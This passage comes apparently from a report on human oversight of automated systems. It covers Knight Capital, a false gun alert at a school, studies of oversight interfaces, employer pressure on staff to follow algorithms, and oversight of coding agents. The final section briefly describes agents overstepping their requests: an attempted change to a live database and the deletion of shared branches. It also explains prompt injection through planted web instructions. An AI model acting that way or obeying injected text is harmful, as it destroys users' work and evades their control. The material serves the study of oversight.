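- it did not display the limits for each account, so the viewer had to know them
- it fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports became inaccurate
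- it could not stop new orders when a position exceeded its limit

The account had a limit of $2 million. By the end, Knight's unwanted positions totalled about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it had bought and those it owed. At an even pace, they would have grown by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit within the first second. A person watching a screen could not have enforced that limit, even with a perfect display and the right number memorised.

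Staff then tried to find the cause while the router kept trading. The search was slow, partly because the account combined positions from several sources. To try to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then began to run the old function too, which made the problem worse.

Staff noticed something was wrong, but nobody disconnected the router quickly. Knight had no procedures for halting it when it behaved abnormally, or for guiding staff through a serious incident. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

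Such guidance would have allowed them to stop the router first and diagnose the fault later. Repairing the router required knowing which code was faulty and where it was, but they could have disconnected it knowing only that it was trading abnormally. If stopping is safe, a stop rule can therefore let staff intervene in time without first diagnosing the fault.

Disconnecting the router over a false alarm would have interrupted genuine customer orders, and the router normally handled about 1% or more of all trading in listed US shares. A useful rule would therefore specify how large an unexplained position has to be and who may act on it without asking. Otherwise an employee might be looking for a manager while the firm is losing the most money.

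Better knowledge alone would probably have reduced the loss without preventing it. Spread evenly over the 45 minutes, the $460 million loss comes to about $10 million a minute. At that rate, the firm would still have lost about $50 million if staff had disconnected the router five minutes after the market opened. Knight had also never written the rule that staff would have needed to know.

Staff could have prevented the incident if they had read and understood the emails. The SEC thought Knight could have averted it by including the emails in its monitoring, or by having a second technician check the installation. An automatic limit on orders would have acted as fast as the router sent them. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

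Knight had also had an earlier warning that its controls were weak. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly generated prices from test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added safeguards against repeating that mistake but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The settlement imposed a $12 million penalty and required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its controls (SEC, 2013).

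### Kenwood High School: telling everyone

On 20 October 2025, an AI system flagged a student holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The system, Omnilert, searches images from school cameras for guns. Security staff corrected the mistake within two minutes, but armed police still confronted the student.

The Baltimore Banner published the school officials' timeline:

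- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert sent an alert for review.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: Safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- 7:17 p.m.: The school's principal reported the alert to a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, the officer called the local police station.
- 7:23 p.m.: Police arrived.

The reviewers recognised the error, had a working control and immediately used it to cancel the alert. They did so in ample time, but the principal was unaware of the cancellation and reported the alert at least 11 minutes later.

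Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated what went wrong. According to the Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation notice. The principal noticed it only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and hearing from police that they had cleared the school grounds.

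The police department said its officers had responded to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon", according to ABC17 News. That description does not mention an AI alert or its cancellation. If the officers heard nothing more, they had no reason to suspect that someone had already dismissed the threat. The student told a local television station that the officers pointed a gun at him and that he wondered whether he was about to die.

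Better knowledge of the district's procedure might have prevented this. Central safety staff notify the police if they confirm an alert, and principals are expected to work directly with them, so a principal who knew the procedure well would have had a reason to wait for the staff's verdict. Officials told investigators that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but there were no attendance logs to prove it. The investigators also found that there had been only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training.

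Relying on knowledge alone would still be risky. The principal had tried to contact safety staff, and a person who sees what looks like a gun and cannot reach them may well call the police regardless of the procedure. If the video itself had been marked "cancelled", the principal would not have had to remember a rule or find a second message.

The district could also wait for the review before alerting principals. It has had thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, so most of the unreviewed alerts caused needless alarm or taught staff to ignore them. But in a real attack, the people in the building would get the warning a minute or two later. Keeping the early alert and updating it on the same screen after the review would avoid this delay.

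The inspector general recommended that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everybody sees alerts in the same format. The report also advised the district to hold training for executive staff and police twice a year and to reconsider how many people receive alerts. Everyone who receives an alert must also learn when it no longer applies, and the Kenwood alert had gone to fifteen people, ten of them in the police department.

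Eight days after the incident, Baltimore County Public Schools' *Commitment to School Safety* (2025) promised more steps to improve staff understanding. The district retrained all its administrators and its police partners in November and said it would adopt the inspector general's recommendations.

### Designing controls that suit the job

The principal's phone and Knight's monitoring tool both made relevant information hard to see. Researchers have begun to ask how to design better screens for overseers. Much of this work concerns non-emergency oversight, where the overseer has a lot to check but is under little time pressure.

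For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, researchers held four workshops with three participants in each. All 12 were computer scientists or psychologists who had experience grading student work. They had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed the experience and designed a better interface on paper.

Most participants began by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found that they could not finish and that this approach saved them little work. One psychologist knew that the task was to oversee the AI, but reverted to "old habits" of grading because the layout of the answers was familiar.

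Afterwards, they proposed checking only some of the answers, including those with zero or full marks, unusual answers, and those of students who had narrowly failed. Their paper designs had filters for finding such cases, and several showed how confident the AI was in its grade. Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each grade and provided only a button to finish the task, hoping to stop users from grading everything again. One of these groups also separated finding errors from correcting them.

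Leaving out the accept button might save time, but it does not suit every legal purpose. Under the ICO's draft criteria, a decision about a person counts as having human involvement only if a reviewer takes part in it. An overseer who checks only borderline grades may be using her time well, but the other students' results would not meet this test because nobody has reviewed them.

An overseer's choice of cases also determines which errors she can find. Some participants preferred answers that were easy or fun to check. One felt bad about taking marks away from students, while another concentrated on saving students from an unfair fail and enjoyed the task more. If all overseers concentrated on preventing unfair fails, they would correct harsh grades and leave overly generous ones unchanged.

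The researchers combined these ideas with a theory of what makes work satisfying and arrived at 12 points for designers to consider. They include making the overseer's role clear, showing what an intervention changed, and keeping the workload manageable. The study did not test whether any of the paper designs helped people catch more errors. Also, no real students' grades were at stake, and participants did the task only once and could stop without consequences after the 20 minutes.

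### Eight tutors over three months

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) studied oversight as part of a real job. Eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used for their exercises. Each tutor reviewed at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. Over three months, the researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

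This kind of review happens after the student has read the assistant's answer, so the tutor is not under time pressure but is too late to protect that student from a mistake. The feedback can help only future students, and only if somebody uses it to change the assistant.

At the first workshop, after six weeks, tutors said that the work was repetitive and that they did not know whether their feedback had any effect. The researchers introduced six changes in week nine.

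| Change | What it allowed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Tutors could select chats by criteria such as length | Tutors valued the control, but still found the work repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Tutors could post a chat for colleagues to discuss | Tutors valued the sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Tutors received comments on their own feedback | Tutors valued it but wanted comments more often |
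| Save for later | Tutors could set a chat aside | It attracted little discussion, though one tutor used it to get advice from colleagues |
| Student messaging | Tutors could send a student a correction | Some used it to intervene more directly, but students could not reply |
| Change in the assistant's behaviour | Researchers revised its standing instructions once, using the tutors' feedback | Tutors valued seeing an effect and wanted regular changes |

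Student messaging comes closest to what was missing at Kenwood, because it let tutors alert students who had received a wrong output. The researchers introduced it partly to make tutors feel more connected to students. Tutors also used it for corrections, which suggests that they also wanted an intervention with a more immediate effect than general feedback.

Even after the changes, tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered, and with good reason. The researchers used the tutors' feedback to alter the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before exposing students to changes based on it. A better screen could have shown the tutors this, but it could not have made the rest of their feedback affect the assistant. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the tutors had very little causal power over the system.

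In questionnaires after the changes, seven of the eight tutors gave higher ratings for how well they understood and could perform the task, and the eighth gave the same rating. Only one tutor rated the work as more connected to other people. The others gave the same or lower ratings, despite the tutors' enthusiasm for peer sharing in the workshop. Faas and colleagues suggest that the peer-sharing feature may have made tutors notice how little contact the task otherwise offered.

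The study included only eight tutors, so these figures cannot support firm conclusions about other workplaces. The tutors had the new interface for only about three weeks, and all of them received it, so there was no comparison group. Their coursework also became heavier towards the end of term, which may have affected their ratings. The study was about how tutors experienced oversight and did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught.

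The tutors had no common standard for how the assistant should behave, and one realised that he had judged the same behaviour in opposite ways in two chats. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard and show where tutors disagree, but that someone in the organisation has to set the standard. Until the teaching team decides how much of a solution a hint may reveal, for example, two tutors can use the same control to steer the assistant in opposite directions.

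## Whether staff are free to disagree with the system

A user can know the rule, spot the error and have a working control, but still leave the wrong output alone because changing it would get her into trouble. Polish managers who forbade changes put their counsellors in that position. An employer can get much the same result without a ban. It can demand reasons for rejecting an output but not for accepting it, require a supervisor to approve each change, or set quotas that leave no time to give reasons or seek approval. It can also count how often each person departs from the system, or blame staff whose overrides turn out to be wrong.

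### What agreeing and disagreeing cost the employee

Suppose a benefits clerk has to accept or reject a system's recommendation. The table uses invented numbers to show how many minutes of work and trouble each choice causes her.

| | Accepting | Rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Handling the case | 1 | 10 |
| Consequences if her choice was wrong | 15 | 60 |

Rejecting the system's output takes a staff member longer than accepting it, because she has to write reasons and find a supervisor. A wrong rejection is also worse for her than a wrong acceptance, because her name is on it. Many wrongly accepted outputs are never discovered, and when one is, she can blame the system.

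Let q be her estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong. Accepting it then takes her 1 + 15q minutes on average, and rejecting it takes 10 + 60(1 − q), so rejecting takes less time only if q is above 0.92. If both kinds of mistake harm the claimant equally, she ought to reject any recommendation she thinks is more likely wrong than right. But she saves time on average by accepting those she thinks are between 50% and 92% likely to be wrong.

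| Change to the rules (invented figures) | How sure she must be before rejecting pays |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Accepting also takes 10 minutes | 80% |
| A wrong rejection costs 15, the same as a wrong acceptance | 80% |
| Both changes | 50% |
| Equal handling time, and no consequences for wrong rejections only | 0% |

The last row shows the opposite problem. If an employer protects her when she overrides the system but still punishes her for wrongly accepting its output, she would do best to reject everything.

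Most people also care about the claimant. If the clerk minds harming someone as much as 100 minutes of trouble, whichever mistake causes the harm, her threshold falls from 92% to 61%, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

### Reasons, approvals and quotas

The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which people immigration officials should consider for enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International obtained manuals and impact assessments for the tool in 2024 after a long freedom-of-information dispute. These documents show that officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but don't have to explain why they accept one. Privacy International fears that officials will rubber-stamp the results. The Home Office says that IPIC is a rules-based workflow tool, not AI, and that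 a caseworker reviews every recommendation. The documents don't show how often officials accept a recommendation they doubt.

Staff find it harder to act on a disagreement with the system when they need someone else's approval. *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Lisa Bannon, Wall Street Journal, 2023) describes Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California whose hospital's software flagged a leukaemia patient for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Beebe thought the alert was wrong, because leukaemia can itself produce the blood results that trigger it. She could depart from the protocol only with a doctor's approval, and she faced discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this exposed him to some risk of infection and added to his bill.

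Bannon also reported a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in the patient's best interest. Of these roughly 250 nurses, 17% could override the decision, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% could not override it at all. The union campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, and nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the true share of nurses prompted in this way may be lower than a quarter. The breakdown still shows how much hospitals differ in letting nurses act on their professional judgement.

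How much an approval rule deters staff depends on who approves and how fast. Allegheny County's call screeners had supervisors in the same office who knew the work. Getting permission is much harder for a night nurse who has to wake a doctor to query an alert.

Speed can make it impossible for staff to disagree with a system, even when they don't need approval to do so. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong investigated the American insurer Cigna for the news organisation ProPublica in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). A program called PXDX picked out claims for tests or treatments that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, taking an average of 1.2 seconds over each.

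Cigna disputed the account, calling PXDX a simple sorting tool that involves no AI and pointing out that the reviews take place after treatment, so they cannot stop a patient from receiving care. Neither point is relevant to whether the doctors were free to disagree. No one was opening files at that pace, and a doctor would have had to open a file before approving one claim in a batch of 50.

### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

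Employers can also measure how closely staff follow a prediction. The best-documented dispute about this concerns UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, and its subsidiary naviHealth. naviHealth manages care after hospital discharge for Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of public insurance for older Americans. Its software, nH Predict, estimates, among other things, how many days a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation.

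The health news site STAT investigated the tool in 2023. KFF Health News' *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege* (2023) summarises STAT's central claim that the company pressed medical staff to follow the algorithm strictly when stopping payments. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT cited internal documents in which managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days. Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, an entry on the STAT series, describes the 1% goal as an overall target and adds that employees risked dismissal if they did not keep to the predictions.

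A 1% margin is very small. If a care coordinator has 20 patients with a predicted stay of 15 days each, or 300 days in total, she may exceed the prediction by only three days across all of them. One patient who needs four extra days would put her over the limit unless others leave early. It is unclear from the public summaries whether the company applied the target to each employee or to its whole business, which would have given individual coordinators more room.

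UnitedHealth rejects the accusation. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services arm, told Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*) that the tool is "used as a guide" and does not make coverage decisions. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, may approve care but not deny it. If they cannot tell whether a service is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors. The company maintains that only these physicians issue denials, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to help schedule reviews of a patient's stay, but the company says it leaves the final schedule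 to their clinical judgement.

On this account, a coordinator who thinks the prediction is too short has the formal authority to approve more days. Whether she is free to use that authority depends on what happens to her afterwards, which is disputed.

Patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, 2026) repeats the allegation that the companies discipline or dismiss employees who deviate from the software's predictions. It also cites *Refusal of Recovery* (U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024), which reports that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. UnitedHealth began using naviHealth in July 2019, so the software may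 have contributed to the rise. But naviHealth also brought new reviewers and procedures, and a higher rate does not by itself show that the denials were wrong or that anyone feared for their job.

No court has decided whether the allegations are true. The judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, and left two based on contract. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. UnitedHealth Group denies any liability in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September.

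A ruling of 9 March 2026 may produce better evidence about pressure on staff. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on such care. The records begin before the insurer adopted nH Predict, so the patients' lawyers can compare how it treated staff before and after. UnitedHealth must also produce documents from its AI Review Board about its oversight of the tool.

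Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everybody affected, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may change, because at a hearing on 1 September she extended the deadline for the patients' experts and invited both sides to propose other changes (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

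### Staff who objected to Robodebt

An employee who cannot change an output may still be able to challenge the system. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a fixed rule rather than AI, shows that this achieves little if managers do not want to listen. From 2015 to 2019 the government compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the two differed and the person did not supply other evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt. Someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could therefore appear to have been earning while on benefits.

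Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Its *Report* (2023) calls the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The scheme raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, although government lawyers had already advised in 2014 that its method of averaging income would not be lawful without new legislation.

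Some front-line staff also saw the problem early. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, took some personal risk in warning managers that the new process was producing wrong debts and had removed checks that officers used to make. In early 2017 she took her concerns to the head of the department. Nobody with the power to stop the scheme acted on her warning, and the government kept relying on averaged income until November 2019.

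Advisers, like clerks, can be allowed to object without anyone having to answer them. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS notes that Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

### Who takes the blame

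The extra blame for a wrong rejection deterred the clerk in the example as much as the extra paperwork did. The EDPS observes that operators may hold back because the system's recommendation could later prove correct. The White House's 2022 guidance on automated systems describes a patient who was refused pain relief because hospital software had confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she traced the mistake and explained it, the doctors were afraid to override the software.

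The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named a related problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

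The operator may well have made a mistake. The distracted safety driver in the fatal Uber crash in Arizona pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, although investigators also faulted the company. Elish's idea draws attention to the company's share of responsibility, which people can overlook once they have an individual to blame, but it does not excuse the driver.

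Elish's argument is consistent with the clerk's example if people are blamed only for failures large enough to attract attention. The risk of blame gives the person closest to the system a reason to catch its errors, but an ordinary wrong refusal of benefits usually goes unnoticed, so agreeing is safe nearly every time. After a disaster, investigators look for whoever approved the output, and that person is blamed for agreeing even though everything in their daily work had encouraged it.

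### Loyalty without a threat

Staff may also follow the system because they think their employer wants them to. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how professionals respond to biased advice, then asked some of them about their reasons. The study began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who played the part of applicants and added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also invested a small loan that tripled in value, then chose how much to return to the lender.

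The researchers used these results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" models used neither characteristic. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between 12 pairs of applicants. One group had no AI, another saw the fair model's grades, and a third saw the generic model's. Participants earned more if an applicant they chose had done well. The researchers told the third group that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate.

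Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, so the warning made no visible difference. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. The generic AI turned this into a bias against women and also shifted their choices against Italians. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the bias by nationality.

Participants often went against the AI's advice, though. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. They had no supervisor, no form to fill in and no penalty for disagreeing, yet biased advice still influenced them. Removing penalties for disagreeing at work would therefore not be enough to prevent discrimination.

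The often-repeated finding that participants put company interests before fairness comes from a much smaller group, thirteen volunteers from the experiment who took part in interviews and workshops afterwards. They saw their role as representing their employer and did not express any willingness to challenge its guidelines. When its interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put its interests first. A group this small cannot show how common the attitude is, but it is plausible that some hiring managers never feel any pressure because they have already accepted that the company's preference should decide.

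The volunteers also asked for more guidance on when to override, and for feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. On its website, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

### The organisation's case for limiting discretion

The same experiment gives employers an argument for controlling overrides. Participants partly used their freedom to favour applicants they personally preferred. Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians to prefer Italians, and these preferences influenced choices as strongly with the fair AI as with no AI. Requiring managers to write down why they rejected a recommendation may discourage them from rejecting applicants for reasons they would not want anyone to read.

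Employers also want consistency. Two claimants in the same circumstances should get the same answer, which is less likely if every clerk may depart from the system as she sees fit. Employers worry about fraud too, since an official who can change results without leaving a record can do favours for friends or take bribes. An insurer also has to control costs. UnitedHealth's lawyers point out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to reduce spending, and that the regulator sees such reviews as a way to prevent inappropriate use of care. A coordinator who approved extra weeks for everybody would be wasting public money.

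These are good reasons to keep records and look for patterns, but most of them apply to acceptances too. A corrupt official can take a bribe to leave a wrong result alone, and a biased one can leave it alone out of prejudice. Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. An employer that examined only the rejections would have missed this. An employer can tell whether overrides make decisions better or worse overall only by checking the outcomes of both overrides and acceptances.

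The reasons for controlling staff decisions do not justify a target for agreement with the system either. A manager can investigate a coordinator whose patients stay unusually long and accept a good explanation. If the manager tells her in advance to keep stays within 1% of the system's prediction, a good explanation no longer helps her.

### What an employer could change

Requiring staff to give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing would remove the imbalance in the Home Office's tool, but long explanations would take too much time. A clerk who spent six minutes explaining each of 100 decisions a day would need ten hours, so she would probably paste in the same sentence every time. Asking for reasons in a random 5% of acceptances would take only half an hour a day and give auditors some explanations to review. But it would hardly change her incentive in each case, because she could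 still agree without explanation 95% of the time.

Making it easier to disagree may work better. The clerk could choose a reason from a short list and add one line, which takes less than a minute and still shows the employer where the system tends to go wrong. The clerk would need to fill in a long form only when a change has serious consequences or cannot be undone. The list has to include a box for other reasons, or staff will tick whatever is closest, as the Polish counsellors did for homeless clients.

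Protected review time is expensive. If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims, they would have needed 25,000 hours, the work of about 75 full-time doctors over those two months. An insurer that can't pay for that could review fewer claims, approve the small ones automatically, or stop describing the result as a doctor's decision. Employers also have to lower quotas to allow for the review time, because a clerk who may take ten minutes over a difficult case but must still finish 100 by the evening gains nothing.

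A promise not to punish good-faith overrides needs a definition of good faith. The fairest test is whether the decision was reasonable given what the employee could see at the time, regardless of the outcome. The employer can apply this test only if it knows what was on the employee's screen. Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, argues that most health plans can show that someone looked at a decision but far fewer can reproduce the data, rules and recommendation as they stood that day. Her article comes from CureIS Healthcare, which supplies the industry and has an interest in making this argument. The point is still sensible, because without such a record an override that went badly will look careless in hindsight. The employer should apply the same test to employees who accepted a wrong output, so that they don't have the clerk's incentive to reject everything.

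Staff also need to see that disagreement has an effect. The White House guidance recommends that when a reviewer overrules a decision, the organisation enter the new decision throughout the system, reverse the effects of the old one, and act to prevent the same error. A nurse whose corrections disappear overnight, or who has to make the same correction every week, will eventually stop making them.

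The Joint Research Centre experiment did not vary any of these conditions, so it does not show how much each would help. An employer could test the short form by using it in one office and keeping the long form in another, provided it checks whether any extra overrides are correct.

### American laws on insurance denials

Several US states have passed laws on who may deny a claim. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a physician or another competent licensed professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, and forbids insurers from using AI alone to deny care on that ground. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making such denials, even in part, and lets the state's insurance commissioner audit how companies use them.

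Arizona's HB 2175 took effect in July 2026. According to Knight, it requires a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. This seems to rule out signing denials in batches, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did. But "solely" raises the same difficulty as it does in the GDPR. A medical director who glances at the file for ten seconds and follows the recommendation has relied on something besides the recommendation, and a regulator would have to show that her judgement was not independent.

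The law also does more to protect patients from hasty denials than to protect doctors from pressure by their employers. Knight mentions no minimum time per case, no ban on targets for agreement with the system, and no protection for a medical director who approves more care than her managers would like. A director with 200 denials in her queue might not have time to think independently about each one, even though the law requires her to.

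Arizona's law may not apply to cases like the one in Minnesota. Federal Medicare law has already displaced most of the patients' state-law claims there, and it could also displace a state's rules on reviewing denials. UnitedHealth also maintains that only physicians issue its denials, after looking at each patient individually, which is roughly what Arizona requires. The alleged pressure falls largely on the care coordinators, who decide whether to approve more days or pass the patient's file to a physician. A law about the medical director's review does not protect a coordinator who approves more days.

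## Everyday oversight of AI agents: approving, interrupting and stopping

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by using other software, for example to edit files, run commands or send emails. A hiring manager can ignore an AI-generated score they distrust, because it has no effect until somebody acts on it, but an agent takes the action itself. Once an agent has deleted a customer's records, it is too late for staff to override that decision.

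Users can approve each action before it happens, limit in advance what the agent may do, watch it and interrupt it, or check its work afterwards and undo any damage. To approve an action, they have to understand it within seconds. To set limits, they have to foresee what could go wrong. To interrupt the agent, they have to know how to stop it, and to undo damage, they have to know what it changed and whether a copy of the original survives.

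Most of the evidence comes from programming. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, software engineering accounts for nearly half of the agent actions run through the public interface of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Programmers probably understand these tools better than most office staff, so anything they find difficult is likely to be harder for a clerk.

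### One coding session

In a fictional session, a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a discount that the checkout applies twice, and then to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent has to ask before it changes a file or runs a command, as Anthropic's Claude Code did by default in early 2026. Several of the session's mishaps come from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 post by Anthropic that draws on the company's internal incident log.

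Before the agent starts, the developer sets rules for what it may do without asking. To save herself clicks, she allows all commands that run Python, a programming language. A Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, so this rule permits almost anything, even though it looks narrow.

The agent then proposes a plan. She needs to know relevant facts that the agent has no access to, for example that the accounts department relies on the old discount figures. Correcting the plan takes little effort at this stage, since nothing has changed yet.

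Next, the agent reads the code and some web pages. Reading changes nothing, but an attacker can plant instructions in a page to redirect the agent to their own purpose (prompt injection). If the agent has read material from outside the company, she has more reason to check its next request closely.

When an agent edits code, a developer can usually undo the changes because version control keeps earlier versions. But it keeps only what somebody has saved to it, so a command that resets the project can permanently destroy an afternoon's work that hasn't been saved there.

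The agent now asks to run a command that changes the structure of a database. She has to know which database the command will change. The change is harmless on a test copy, but on the live database it could damage customers' orders, which she could recover only from a backup. Anthropic's log includes an attempt to make such changes to a live database.

The last job, cleaning up branches, can permanently destroy work if no colleague has a copy, even though it sounds the least risky. In Anthropic's example, an agent given a similar request matched branches on the shared server by name and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Publishing is even harder to reverse. If the agent posts a confidential script on a public site, she can take the page down but cannot recall copies that others have made. If it exposes a password, she can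 cancel it, but someone may already have used it.

A developer who reviews the changed lines of code after an agent finishes a task can find them all correct and still miss that the agent deleted the wrong branches. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, distinguishes checking code from approving actions, whose effects may never appear in the code. It adds that little is known about whether developers who review code carefully look as closely at the actions.

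### How 17 developers oversee their agents

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about what they do in such sessions. Each interview lasted about an hour and took place in July or August 2025. Twelve of the developers used agents daily, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, which employs the researchers and sells its own coding agent. Developers elsewhere were reluctant to take part because of confidentiality agreements and competition.

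| Form of oversight | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Changed settings, listed forbidden actions, wrote standing instructions | They knew little about how the agent worked, and several felt they had little control |
| Planning with the agent | Drafted plans, split up tasks, supplied pieces of code | They could not tell how much detail the agent needed |
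| Watching it work | Glanced at its log and stated reasoning, sometimes stopped it | Its stated reasons could be wrong, and correcting it midway often failed |
| Review afterwards | Read the changes and ran tests | The code was unfamiliar and plentiful, and every fix meant reviewing it again |

Few developers watched their agents work. Most never made a point of reading the reasoning during a run, and they noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as the run taking unusually long. One developer found that an agent that had gone off course did not recover when given better information, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

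Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers didn't need to watch their agents work because they gave them small tasks that finished quickly. That may be changing, and developers can learn much less from a glance at the end of a long task than a short one. The Decoder reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, though the typical stretch stayed at around 45 seconds.

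Review afterwards was what participants talked about most, and they relied on four rules of thumb to get through it:

- If the plan was good, the agent's work probably was too.
- If the code passes its tests, it is correct.
- A quick look will reveal any serious problem.
- In an unfamiliar area, it is reasonable to trust the agent.

Each rule saves time but has an obvious weakness. An agent can depart from its plan. Tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and in some cases the agent had also written the tests. One participant argued that people could stop reading agents' code altogether, but only if they took full responsibility for checking the tests. Another had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but they said they were no judge of the language, so their reading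 was a weak check.

Developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. The researchers regard the rules of thumb as necessary because there was too much work for anyone to check in full. They did not measure how many errors the developers caught, so the study cannot show which rules of thumb are safe. The four forms of oversight also partly reflect the interview questions, which asked what people did before, during and after the agent's work.

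### How often users approve

Anthropic's March post reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts asking permission for an action. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

A high approval rate does not prove that users have stopped reading. If two commands in every hundred deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%. The higher rejection rate for plans also doesn't show that users examine them more carefully, since people often send a plan back to improve it rather than because it is dangerous. As with the Polish counsellors' 0.58%, we can't tell how well users catch bad actions without knowing what share of them they refused.

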